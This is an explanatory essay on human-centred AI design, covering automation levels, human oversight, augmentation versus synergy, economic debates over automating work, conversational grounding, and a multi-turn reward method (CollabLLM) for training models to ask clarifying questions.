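# Human-Centred AI Design: Communication, Collaboration and Human Oversight

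## What does it mean to design AI around people?

Human-centred AI design starts from people's needs and aims to increase their abilities and keep them in control. It grew out of human-centred design, which took shape in the 1980s, when personal computers were spreading but engineers still built them mainly for experts. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (Xu, 2026) presents human-centred AI as both a philosophy and a working method that complements the prevailing technology-centred approach. In *AI Designed With Humans in Mind* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2022), the roboticist Angelique Taylor says the human-centred approach first asks how useful and interpretable a system is for its users, instead of what the system can do. The approach has critics, and some of the disagreement arises because people use a few similar phrases to mean quite different things.

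Suppose the owner of a small bakery needs a lease for a second shop. In one arrangement, she types two sentences into an AI system, which drafts the lease and emails it to the landlord. In a second, the system drafts the same lease but holds it until her lawyer reads it and presses an "approve" button. In a third, the lawyer and the system work on the lease together from the start. The lawyer explains that the bakery may have to close early if the ovens fail inspection. The system proposes two break clauses and flags a conflict between one of them and the deposit terms. The lawyer rewrites that clause, and they continue this way until the lease is finished.

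Whether each of these versions is human-centred depends on whose needs guided its design, and the amount of human activity is a poor measure of that. The approve button puts a human in the loop, meaning that a person must supply an input, a judgement or an approval before the system proceeds. But that version was not designed around the lawyer if the software company added the button so that she would be blamed for a bad clause, and gave her forty pages with nothing to show which terms are unusual. A baker who only wants her trade association's standard form with the names filled in may be best served by the system working alone. Human-likeness is a separate property, which concerns how the system behaves. Any of the three versions could have a first name and a chatty manner, or could look like a plain form.

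A human is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The lawyer would be on the loop if the system negotiated with the landlord by email while she followed the exchange and could halt it. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a review of the European Union's AI Act, ties this arrangement to checking, monitoring and supervising, and reserves "in the loop" for situations in which people need to take an active part in the decision. Human oversight, which the Act makes a legal duty for some systems, is the broader term for people monitoring, checking, correcting or stopping an AI system. If the lawyer is distracted, the lease stays in the drafts folder when she is in the loop but goes out when she is on the loop.

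### From symbiosis to shared initiative

The idea of dividing thinking between people and machines came before machines that could do their part. In 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He looked things up, plotted graphs, and spent several hours converting other people's measurements into comparable form, after which he found the answer in seconds. He admitted that one person's record of his own work was weak evidence, but it suggested a division of labour that *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) spelled out. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between.

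In 1960, Licklider contrasted this partnership with systems that engineers had tried and failed to automate completely. In those systems, he wrote, "the men who remain are there more to help than to be helped." This fairly describes a human in the loop whom the design does not serve. He also expected the partnership to be temporary. He was willing to concede that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of its work, and thought people and computers might work together for 10 or 500 years before then.

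In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it in the way their needs require, and solve it. He gave the example of an architect at a screen, working with a computer he called a "clerk". The architect sketches a building on a hillside and enters wall heights and floor thicknesses. The computer redraws the scene and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person with their equipment, language and methods, so giving a faster computer to someone who still worked in the old way would have fallen well short of his aim.

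Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, reads these two texts as the founding documents of rival traditions, with Licklider's computer as a colleague and Engelbart's as a tool. This reading has some merit, but the texts do not divide so neatly. Engelbart gave the computer a human job title, "clerk". Licklider, whom Tong credits with a "co-equal" partnership, gave the computer "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and in recognising what is relevant.

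*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms, and set out ten levels of automation that later designers argued over. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves, as with the lawyer and her button. One level higher, the computer acts unless the person stops it in time. At the top, it decides and acts without regard to the person.

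By the 1990s, researchers on computer interfaces disagreed about how much a program should do without being asked. Some wanted better ways for people to operate software directly, and others wanted software "agents" that would sense what the user was doing and act on it. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed combining the two approaches in a "mixed-initiative" interface, where either the user or the program can take the next step. Horvitz's test system, LookOut, read an email as the user opened it, estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting, and then either waited, asked the user, or opened the calendar with the details filled in.

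A short calculation determines whether the system should act or wait. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the help, *B* the benefit of acting when they do, and *H* the harm of acting when they do not. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, and so when *p* is greater than *H* / (*B* + *H*). If a good guess is worth 6 units to the user and an unwanted interruption does 2 units of harm, the system should act when *p* is above 25 per cent. If the harm rises to 18 units, the threshold rises to 75 per cent. For in-between cases, the system could ask the user. This approach differs from picking a level of automation on a scale, because the right amount of initiative changes from one email to the next.

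LookOut also shows that a system's human-likeness can be separated from the rest of its design. It could present the same analysis through ordinary dialog boxes or through an animated character that spoke and listened for a reply.

### Shneiderman's two dimensions

Ten levels on a single line carry a premise, which is that each step towards automation is a step away from human control. The same premise underlies the six levels that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars, from no automation to full autonomy. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects it. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, draws human control and computer automation as two separate axes, each running from low to high, so that a design can be high on both. (Even Sheridan, he notes, remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously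 than expected.)

A phone camera illustrates this well. The software automatically sets the aperture and focus, compensates for shaking hands and adjusts for difficult light. The person previews the picture, chooses the frame and the moment, and can touch the screen to refocus if the software has focused on a bush instead of the friend behind it. The table places familiar devices in all four quadrants, along with four versions of a hospital pain-relief device, an example that Shneiderman works through in detail.

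| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle, piano. Pain relief: the patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes guards against overdosing. | Phone camera. Pain relief: the patient squeezes a trigger, sensors and machine learning set a suitable dose, the patient can find out why a limit applies, and a control centre watches over hundreds of devices. |
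| **Low human control** | Clock, mousetrap. Pain relief: a drip bag delivers a fixed amount. | Airbag, pacemaker. Pain relief: a machine chooses the dose from the time of day and body sensors, which do not measure the pain the patient feels. |

Shneiderman recommends combining high human control with high automation for complex, poorly understood tasks in changing circumstances. He thinks full computer control is correct where there is no time for a person to intervene, as with an airbag or anti-lock brakes, and he accepts low human control for predictable, well-understood work such as changing gear in an automatic car. Full human control is right where people value the activity itself. People play the piano, bake and ride bicycles partly for the pleasure of getting better at it, and a machine that took over would remove that pleasure.

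Automation and human control can also each go too far. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Software meant to prevent stalls was reading a faulty sensor and, as Taylor recounts, kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to pull up. Shneiderman says that the designers believed the system could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and the pilots were not trained to override it. His examples of excessive human control are mistakes that a simple lock prevents. For instance, a pilot can engage reverse thrust only once a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground, a restriction to which pilots are unlikely to object.

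A weakness of the framework is that its axes have no units, so the same system can reasonably be placed in different positions. Taylor places the Da Vinci surgical robot at high human control and low automation. Shneiderman's paper offers surgical robots as an example of well-designed automation that gives surgeons finer control, which suggests they are high on both. Shneiderman partly acknowledges the problem by listing objective measures of control and autonomy as a matter for future research. Until those exist, whether a system counts as "high on both" depends a good deal on who is rating it. The framework works better as a prompt for designers, who might otherwise never try to combine high control with high automation, than as a way of grading finished products.

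The framework also explains why Shneiderman is unenthusiastic about human-like machines and objects to calling computers "teammates". In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2022) distinguishes two goals of AI research: emulating human behaviour and building useful applications. He values both, but thinks designers make a mistake when they let the goal of emulation shape their products, because many users would prefer a product they can understand, predict and control to one that resembles a person.

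### When the machine is faster than the person

The main objection to the two-axis picture is that some systems, unlike a camera that gives the photographer time to move the focus, act too fast for people to use the control they have on paper. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader can react, which makes the traders' authority meaningless. The paper supports Shneiderman's framework and uses the example to warn against too much autonomy, but the example also counts against the framework. If the automation is valuable because it is fast, slowing it to a human pace gives up that value, so control and automation trade off after all. *On some Foundational Aspects of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a similar clash between the human-centred vision and the demand for ever more autonomous systems.

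Shneiderman's examples together suggest a reply. He grants that airbags and pacemakers leave no time for human intervention, and asks for careful design, extensive testing, and monitoring once the devices are in wide use. Trading algorithms have caused "flash crashes" that lost billions of dollars within minutes, but he points out that market managers with adequate logs can often repair the damage. In these cases people exercise control before or after the event. In The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022), he also calls it "misguided" to treat automation and human control as a zero-sum game, since designers can automate some tasks heavily while keeping human control for "creative and personal preference tasks".

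He probably concedes more than he intends with that last remark. The camera scores high on both axes because its designers split the job between the software, which sets the exposure, and the person, who composes the picture. Within each part, human control still comes at the expense of automation, since someone who sets the focus by hand has switched off a little of the automation. So the framework works best where a job divides cleanly and the fast part is either narrow enough to test beforehand, like inflating an airbag, or possible to undo, like many financial trades.

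Shneiderman's chart does not fit tasks that are both poorly understood and very fast. By his account, poorly understood tasks in varied settings need high human control, while tasks that demand very rapid action cannot have it. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal using tools such as a browser or a code editor, can easily be given a task of both kinds, and can take its next dozen steps while a person is still reading about the last one. Shneiderman also leaves open two difficulties that apply even at slower speeds. People who leave a task to a machine may lose the skill they would need when the machine fails (deskilling), and people who rarely have to act find it hard to stay alert.

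### Doing better than before, and doing better than the machine

Human-centred design is meant to improve people's work as well as give them control, and "improve" can mean two things. Suppose the baker's lawyer checks 100 contract clauses and judges 70 correctly by herself, the AI judges 85 correctly by itself, and together they judge 80 correctly. This is human augmentation, because the lawyer does better with AI than without it. It is not human–AI synergy, also called complementarity, because that requires the two together to outperform both the lawyer alone and the AI alone. Tong uses "negative synergy" for a team that does worse than the AI alone, as this one does.

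Adding a competent lawyer can lower the score if she overrules more of the AI's correct judgements than she corrects of its mistakes. She might have corrected 5 of the AI's 15 mistakes and overruled 10 of its correct judgements. Had she corrected 9 and overruled only 4, the pair would have reached 90, achieving synergy as well as augmentation. The result depends on how well she can tell when the AI is wrong, which is a different skill from judging clauses.

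The two measures also respond differently when the AI improves. If the AI alone had scored 75 instead of 85, the same joint score of 80 would have counted as synergy. A better AI can therefore eliminate the synergy even if the lawyer and the pair perform as well as before, while her gain over working unaided stays the same. A company selling the software could truthfully advertise that it lifts lawyers from 70 to 80, but a law firm deciding whether to keep a lawyer on the task would also want to know that the AI alone scores 85.

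Augmentation is relevant to the claim that AI helps people, and synergy to the claim that people improve on AI. A third claim is that people can stop AI from doing harm. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this, because mistakes in some clauses can cost far more than mistakes in others. If one of the hundred clauses gives the bakery unlimited liability for a fire in the building, a lawyer and AI that together score 80 and catch that clause protect the baker better than an AI that scores 85 and misses it. But the lawyer could also focus on the commas, raise the score to 90, and still approve the fire clause.

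## Why build AI to work with people instead of replacing them?

A law firm whose AI scores 85 alone and 80 with a lawyer has a reason to take the lawyer off the task. People who would instead keep her and redesign the system so that the pair does better give four main reasons apart from safety. First, she and her client may not know what they want until they see a draft. Second, she knows things about the bakery that nobody has written down. Third, her pay and influence depend on her being hard to replace. Fourth, some people think a person should be the author of such work and answer for it. These reasons rest on different premises, so a better AI could weaken one without affecting the others.

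### Finding out what you want

A baker asks for a standard lease, reads the draft and discovers that she cares a lot about who repairs the extractor fan. She couldn't have included this in her instructions because she hadn't thought of it. The argument from specification is that people learn part of what they want by looking at partial results, and early choices constrain later ones, so a system that people can correct along the way should serve them better than one that returns only a finished product.

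Gabriel Unger, an economist at Stanford, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, think most AI agents are built for delegation rather than collaboration. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), they describe delegation as giving an instruction, walking away and coming back to check. Many systems with a human in the loop also involve the person only at the start and the finish. *From Watching to Steering* (2026), a study of people who use coding agents, reports that users need to redirect a job midway without losing the parts that have gone well.

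Suppose a job contains ten choices that matter to the user, and the agent has a 90 per cent chance of guessing each one correctly, independently of the others. It gets all ten right only 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 10). At 99 per cent per choice, the figure rises to 90 per cent, and there is much less to correct. But longer jobs contain more choices, and with a hundred of them, an agent that is 99 per cent accurate gets them all right only 37 per cent of the time. The need for correction shrinks only if agents get better at understanding their users faster than users give them longer jobs.

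The strongest objection is that people can correct an AI's work without collaborating on it. If an agent can produce a finished lease in two minutes for pennies, the baker can read it, complain about the fan and get another. Or the agent can ask her five good questions at the outset, as a human solicitor would. Either way she is still delegating, which serves her badly only if she cannot spot the fault in the finished document, or if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as sending the lease to the landlord.

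### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) made the classic case for local knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an argument about central planning. He pointed out that nearly everyone knows something useful about their own time and place that no one else knows. A shipper, for example, makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. A planning office cannot collect such facts in time, so Hayek wanted the people who know them to help make the decisions that depend on them.

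In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott used the Greek word *mētis* for the practical knowledge that people gain by doing something and cannot fully reduce to rules. He described how German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, which suited their timber tables. The first crop did well, but later ones did badly because the tables left out the soil and undergrowth that the trees depended on.

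AI models learn from records, so they may miss both kinds of knowledge. Unger and Narayanan give the example of a model trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings but none of the sketches and revisions behind them. It might produce a similar picture but could not explain how to paint one. Software is unusual because public repositories record how programmers build and change their code. Law, medicine and many sciences have no comparable records.

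This argument is vulnerable because knowledge that hasn't been written down can still be recorded later. Unger and Narayanan themselves describe a "quiet gold rush" for records of how people work. Mercor collects them across many occupations, and Meta studies its own employees. Sometimes experts supply the material themselves. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) describe a Schneider Electric assistant that compares pictures of faulty equipment with a large database of past problems, most of which experienced electricians had documented.

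Hayek's reasoning also favours whoever is on the spot, and that includes an agent that reads the bakery's emails, bookings and oven sensors. The agent still lacks what the baker has never typed and what she would rather keep to herself. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago proposes using this knowledge by giving people models that they alone control and that learn from their own data, so that they keep the benefit of what they know. Drago co-founded a company to make such models, so he has a stake in the proposal.

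### Bargaining power and new work

Knowledge that only one person holds also gives that person leverage. Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that someone who controls an asset a business cannot do without can ask for higher pay and a say in decisions. A worker's knowledge is such an asset because an employer cannot own it. Once a machine holds the same knowledge, the machine's owner can copy it, sell it and gather it in one place. This makes the worker replaceable and concentrates economic power, which tends to bring political power with it.

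A government could share out the proceeds of an automated economy, but people whose work nobody needs would have little power to make it do so. Brynjolfsson calls this the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge machines by whether they could pass for a human in conversation. He argues that people remain indispensable and keep their bargaining power when AI extends what they can do instead of imitating them.

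He also thinks imitation creates less wealth. If Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had built machines to do every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had unlimited pots and tunics, and machines to bleed the sick, but nothing close to modern living standards. Most economic value since then has come from new goods, and about 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But the example only covers machines that copy existing jobs. A machine that could do research would have given the Greeks new goods too.

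Acemoglu and colleagues define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do, a definition that few technologies meet.

| Kind of technology | Example | Effect on workers' expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | More useful, but higher output may lower its price | Ambiguous |
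| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | More useful, but higher output may lower its price | Ambiguous |
| Automating | A robot that installs cables | Obsolete | No |
| Expertise-levelling | A blood oximeter, which lets a technician take a reading that once needed a laboratory | Newcomers gain, established experts may lose | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating | Fibre optics and occupancy sensors, which electricians must learn to install | New expertise in demand | Yes |

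They illustrate the difference with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, who earn a median of $79,000 in the United States. A tool that lets "any kid with a screwdriver" service a plane would lower mechanics' pay, even if airlines still needed people to do the work. An assistant that helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults would extend their skills but also help novices compete with veterans. A third tool, which trains mechanics to service spacecraft, would threaten very few workers because the job is still so rare.

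The scheme shows that augmenting people does not guarantee that they gain. The lawyer who rises from 70 to 80 may earn less if every other lawyer rises too. The gain was clearer for couriers with hearing impairments at a Chinese delivery platform, which gave them a chatbot that turned their text into speech and customers' speech into text. The chatbot closed the gap between their customer reviews and those of other couriers.

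In *wtf is pro worker ai*, the economist Joshua Gans says he thinks the concept of pro-worker AI is confused. He observes that expertise commands a high price partly because it is scarce, so a technology that spreads a capability will often make it less valuable. By that standard, universal schooling was not clearly pro-worker, since it ended the premium on being able to read. He adds that nobody can reliably predict which category a tool will fall into, and that the policies the three economists recommend have no obvious connection to a specific market failure.

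Gans is right about the label. The spacecraft tool passes the test only because it has no established workers to compete with, and Acemoglu and colleagues concede that such workers will exist within a few years. But his objection does not refute Brynjolfsson's point about power. Automation can move knowledge from many people to one owner, whereas schooling spread it among many people who each kept their share.

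### Whose work it is

Nearly the same software can assist one worker and direct another. Acemoglu and colleagues compare Empowerment Companion, which guides cleaners through their tasks and is meant to build their independence, with the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the technology differs little. The writer Cory Doctorow calls a person assisted by a machine a "centaur" and a person directed by one a "reverse centaur", as Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) explains.

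The argument from agency and responsibility is that people should direct AI systems, as "centaurs", even when having the systems direct them would be more productive. One premise is that people value making something of their own. The other is that they can fairly be held responsible for a result only if they understood it and could have changed it. *TRACE* (2026), a set of principles for research teams that use AI agents, applies this to science by asking researchers to accept each result themselves. An agent's many small decisions add up, and a researcher who ignores them is in effect no longer taking part in the project.

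There is some evidence that people lose their sense of authorship when they hand work over to AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which 54 people wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or unaided. Those who used the model felt the least ownership of their essays, and in the first session 83 per cent of them could not accurately quote the essay they had just finished. The experiment was small, and other researchers have published criticisms of its analysis. Unger and Narayanan report a related complaint from programmers, many of whom say that supervising agents leaves them overloaded and without the absorption they used to feel when writing code.

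People can end up with responsibility but without agency. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, say that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users. Users are told to audit, review and double-check, but the products give them almost no means of doing so. They are like a lawyer who is given forty pages to read and only an approve button.

Responsibility may not require collaboration. A company is already responsible for a faulty kettle that no single employee made, and the law could treat a faulty lease the same way. Authorship is harder to transfer, because a legal rule cannot make the lease the lawyer's work if she did not shape it. But authorship matters mainly to her, and a client worried about the fire clause may reasonably prefer the better lease.

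### Why the effort goes into automation

Much of the industry aims at automation despite these arguments. Unger and Narayanan accept that automation is often good, but they think the industry favours it too heavily. They partly blame economic incentives and partly the culture of computer science, including what universities teach. The field treats artificial general intelligence, a system able to do by itself everything a person can, as its end goal. Many of its members also assume that AI inherently tends towards automation, so they see no choice to make.

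Research habits reinforce this assumption. Developers judge an agent by its final output and give no credit for the intermediate steps, which a human partner would need to see. Unger and Narayanan ask readers to imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents produced only the machine-readable form of a program. Programmers could not read or alter the result, and the agents would replace them instead of making them more capable. Unger and Narayanan think most professions are heading for a similar situation. The remedies they propose include agents that show their working, respond at conversational speed and accept guidance throughout a job.

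Brynjolfsson offers a simpler explanation. A researcher who sets out to copy a human ability knows that the task is possible and useful, while one who looks for something neither people nor machines have done knows neither. Managers like automation because they can swap a machine into an existing process and measure the saving. The American tax system adds a push, with a top federal rate in 2021 of 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. (Unger works at the Stanford laboratory that Brynjolfsson directed when he wrote this, so their agreement is not quite independent.)

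Nobody has measured the bias well. Acemoglu and colleagues say that no authoritative estimates exist and call their own view an informal assessment.

Unger and Narayanan propose a bottom-up, market-driven way to change course. They see a start in the small but growing number of businesses that have turned to collaboration after disappointing attempts at automation. Acemoglu and colleagues instead propose action in nine areas of public policy, from tax to antitrust. Persuasion's *AI Will Create Work, Not Decimate It* shares Unger and Narayanan's confidence in markets, arguing that entrepreneurs look for new ways to combine people and machines as well as ways to cut labour. Drago expects demand to come from workers, who will pay for tools that keep them employable. Workers outnumber firms, so companies that serve them can learn and improve faster.

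A market will correct the bias only if buyers want what is most productive, and Acemoglu and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they do. When skilled workers earn more than they could elsewhere, managers can gain by making them replaceable, even if total output falls, as long as the shareholders' portion grows. Drago acknowledges that his market also has a weakness, because workers who have already lost their incomes cannot buy tools to protect them.

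### The case for full automation

The Star's *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025) recalls that technology executives used to tell its reporter they were augmenting workers, not automating them, which the reporter regarded as a polite lie. The founders of the start-up Mechanize do not make that claim. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) call the choice between replacing and assisting workers false, arguing that fully autonomous agents will be so useful that somebody will build them.

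Their central argument is that systems that need a person are limited by that person's time. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, so the number of clean rooms depends on the number of cleaners, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once with nobody present. Similarly, if collaborating on a lease takes 40 minutes of the lawyer's time, a thousand leases take about 670 hours, however fast the AI becomes. As computing gets cheaper, her time makes up a growing share of the price. The landlord and the baker are paying for a lease, and a rival firm that leaves her out can charge them less.

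This is no longer a distant prospect in software, where agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An interview from November 2026, trend's *Peter Steinberger*, describes how this has changed the work of one developer at OpenAI. A year earlier he typed a command, looked at the result and typed another. Now he sets broad goals, tells his agents to do as much as they can alone, and asks them to save their questions for his return. He estimated that about 50 agents were working for him as he spoke, which is more than anyone could hold a running conversation with.

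Barnett and colleagues also argue that nobody can steer technology for long. Inventions tend to arrive as soon as they are possible, often in two places at once, as when Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult separately found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Societies can give up a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, but not one that offers a decisive advantage, such as nuclear weapons. Barnett and colleagues think people should welcome the result, because automated research could bring cures that extend billions of lives.

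Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts, and that governments and investors supported renewable energy for years before it could compete on price. These examples are evidence against the strong claim that humanity will develop the same technologies in the same order whatever it chooses. They are weaker evidence against the argument about bottlenecks, which assumes only that firms compete and customers care about price. A better answer to that argument is that the stated price often leaves out some of the costs. Margondai and colleagues note that claims of AI doing professional tasks a hundred times faster and cheaper are usually based only on the computing, and omit the human work of specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it into the rest of the work.

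Drago also quotes an earlier article by Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, who put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. Mechanize answers that governments already redistribute income on a large scale and would continue to. Brynjolfsson thinks people without bargaining power could not enforce that promise.

### How the arguments fare as AI improves

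Some advocates of collaboration base their case on AI's faults. Acemoglu and colleagues say that an automated system must be nearly flawless to be useful, whereas a tool that assists a person, such as a doctor's stethoscope, can help without being perfect. They also doubt that artificial general intelligence is close. In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, Manyika and Autor (2025) expect AI to remain unfit for widespread full automation for another decade, so they recommend designing it to collaborate with people in the meantime. Their forecast already looks doubtful in software.

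The specification argument weakens in the same way, though not completely. Steinberger's agents still bring him questions, but he answers them in batches instead of watching each step. The baker will still discover that she cares about extractor fans, but a quick draft may be all she needs to discover it. Local knowledge becomes a weaker reason to involve people as agents read more of what people write and record. It remains a reason because new facts arise every day and people will not share all of them.

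Brynjolfsson's worry about power becomes more serious as AI improves, since withholding labour gives workers no leverage once a machine can do everything well. But his remedy works only while people can still add something. Beyond that point, no design choice will preserve their wages. *Steering Technological Progress*, a theoretical paper on directing innovation towards workers' interests, finds that the case for steering gets stronger as technology devalues labour, but only up to a critical threshold. After that, income would have to come from ownership or redistribution. In his keynote talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan advises researchers to cultivate agency, taste and judgement, but he considers his outlook sound only until some break in the trend, such as AI that improves itself.

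People can want their work to be their own even when a machine would do it better. A lawyer, for example, can want a lease to express her judgement even if the AI writes better clauses, but she may have to find a client who will pay for that.

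## How can an AI be built to communicate and collaborate with people?

If a lawyer wants an AI-drafted lease to express her judgement, she first has to communicate that judgement to the AI. *Grounding in Communication* (1991), by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, describes how people do this with one another through grounding, the work two parties do in conversation to make sure they understand each other. On their account, a speaker's contribution is complete only when the listener gives some sign of having understood, such as a nod, a relevant reply or a question. The two carry on until both believe they understand each other well enough for the purpose at hand. This is why people repeat a phone number back to confirm it but don't do the same with a joke.

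Suppose that on Wednesday the 3rd the baker types, "Order double the flour for next Friday," and her AI system replies, "Done!" She means Friday the 12th, when she is baking for a wedding, but the system interprets "next Friday" as the 5th. On the 5th, 200 kilos of flour arrive at a storeroom that holds 120, and in the week of the wedding she gets only her usual delivery. If she had phoned the mill, the clerk would probably have asked, "This Friday or the one after?" She would have said, "The one after, it's for a wedding," and the clerk might have suggested a finer flour for the cakes.

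The system would have replied "Done!" whichever Friday it had in mind, so the reply didn't show whether it had understood, and the baker had no chance to notice the mistake. "Done, 200 kilos arriving on Friday the 5th" would have exposed the mistake without a question. Clark and Brennan observed that people try to keep the combined effort of both parties low. The clerk's question takes three seconds and saves an afternoon of phone calls, whereas a question about the colour of the sacks would be a nuisance. A system that grounds well therefore asks when a wrong guess is likely or would cause serious trouble, much as Horvitz's email assistant did, and otherwise says what it has assumed.

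### When good advice goes missing

Poor grounding can keep people from benefiting from most of a model's knowledge. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Participants read medical scenarios from a set of ten and decided what might be wrong and what to do.

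When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and picked the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and picked the right action in less than 44.2 per cent. They did no better than the group without the models, so the trial showed neither augmentation nor synergy.

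The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions. Many users left out important symptoms, even though they had the scenario in front of them, and the models often answered without asking for more information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations, but usually among several others, and many users did not include it in their answer. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of the same brain haemorrhage in similar terms, but one reply recommended emergency care and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

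There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these results today. The participants were acting out a case, and someone with a real headache has more reason to press for a clear answer. The models also date from 2024, and current ones have more medical knowledge. But a lack of medical knowledge explains little of the gap, since the older models already named a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time. A newer model would help these users if it asked for the missing symptoms and made one recommendation stand out, and exam scores measure neither ability.

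Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with patients simulated by a language model. The simulations did not predict how badly real people would do. This matters because the most developed attempt to train models to ask better questions relies on simulated users.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

Chatbots tend to answer at once partly because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's replies, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. The reward normally depends on a single reply. A clarifying question contains no answer, so it tends to look worse than a confident draft, even if the draft later turns out to be useless.

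*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model writes one immediately, but it also converts everything to lower case and removes common words such as "the", which the user didn't ask for. The user objects and the model revises the code, but the final version is still wrong. A model trained with the CollabLLM method first asks which splitting tool the user wants and how to handle errors, and its code then passes every test. When Wu and colleagues had a language model rate the two opening replies for helpfulness, it rated the one that led to the wrong code higher because that reply looked more complete.

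Their remedy is to score a reply by how the conversation is likely to turn out. The model being trained writes a reply, a second language model plays the user and responds, and the two continue for a few turns. The trainer scores the resulting conversation, repeats the simulation to allow for chance, and takes the average. In slightly simplified notation, the multi-turn reward for a reply is:

MR(*m*) = E[ *R*(*h* + *m* + *f*, *g*) ]

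where *R* = *S* − min(*λN*, 1) + *J*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *m* | The reply under evaluation |
| *h* | The conversation so far, including the user's latest message |
| *f* | One simulated continuation after the reply |
| *g* | The user's goal, which the simulated user knows and the model does not |
| E | The average over the simulated continuations |
| *R* | The score for the conversation as a whole |
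| *S* | How well the final product matches a reference answer for the goal |
| *N* | The number of tokens (word fragments) in the conversation |
| *λ* | The penalty per token, with the total penalty capped at 1 |
| *J* | A language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was |

Suppose the baker asks for a letter to her landlord about the broken extractor fan, and every 1,000 tokens subtract 0.1 from the score. If the model writes the letter immediately, one simulated conversation ends with a letter worth 0.4 after 4,000 tokens and an engagement rating of 0.3, for a total of 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.3. Another has the same length and engagement rating but ends with a letter worth 0.6, for a total of 0.5. The average is 0.4. If the model first asks whether she wants to stay on good terms with her landlord, two simulations might end at 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.3 and 0.7 − 0.3 +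 0.7 = 1.1, an average of 1.2. The question would have earned nothing for *S* if it had been scored on its own, because it contains no letter.

Simulating more turns ahead takes more computing. Wu and colleagues tried one, two and three turns and settled on two as a reasonable compromise. They then used the rewards to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. In the tests, the simulated user's goal was to get a particular article, a piece of code or the answer to a maths problem. The table compares the trained model with the original, and with the original when it was instructed to ask questions.

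| | Original model | Original, told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article: similarity to the target text (BLEU score) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: share passing the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths: share correct | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity of the article conversations, rated by a language model | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Tokens per maths conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

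Wu and colleagues summarise the first three rows as an average relative improvement of 18.5 per cent over the better of the two comparison models. In points, the gains are 1.8, 2 and 4. The gain in interactivity is much larger but less informative, because a language model's rating of engagement was part of the reward. The shorter conversations are more encouraging, because a model could easily have raised its engagement score by chatting more, and this one did better with less text.

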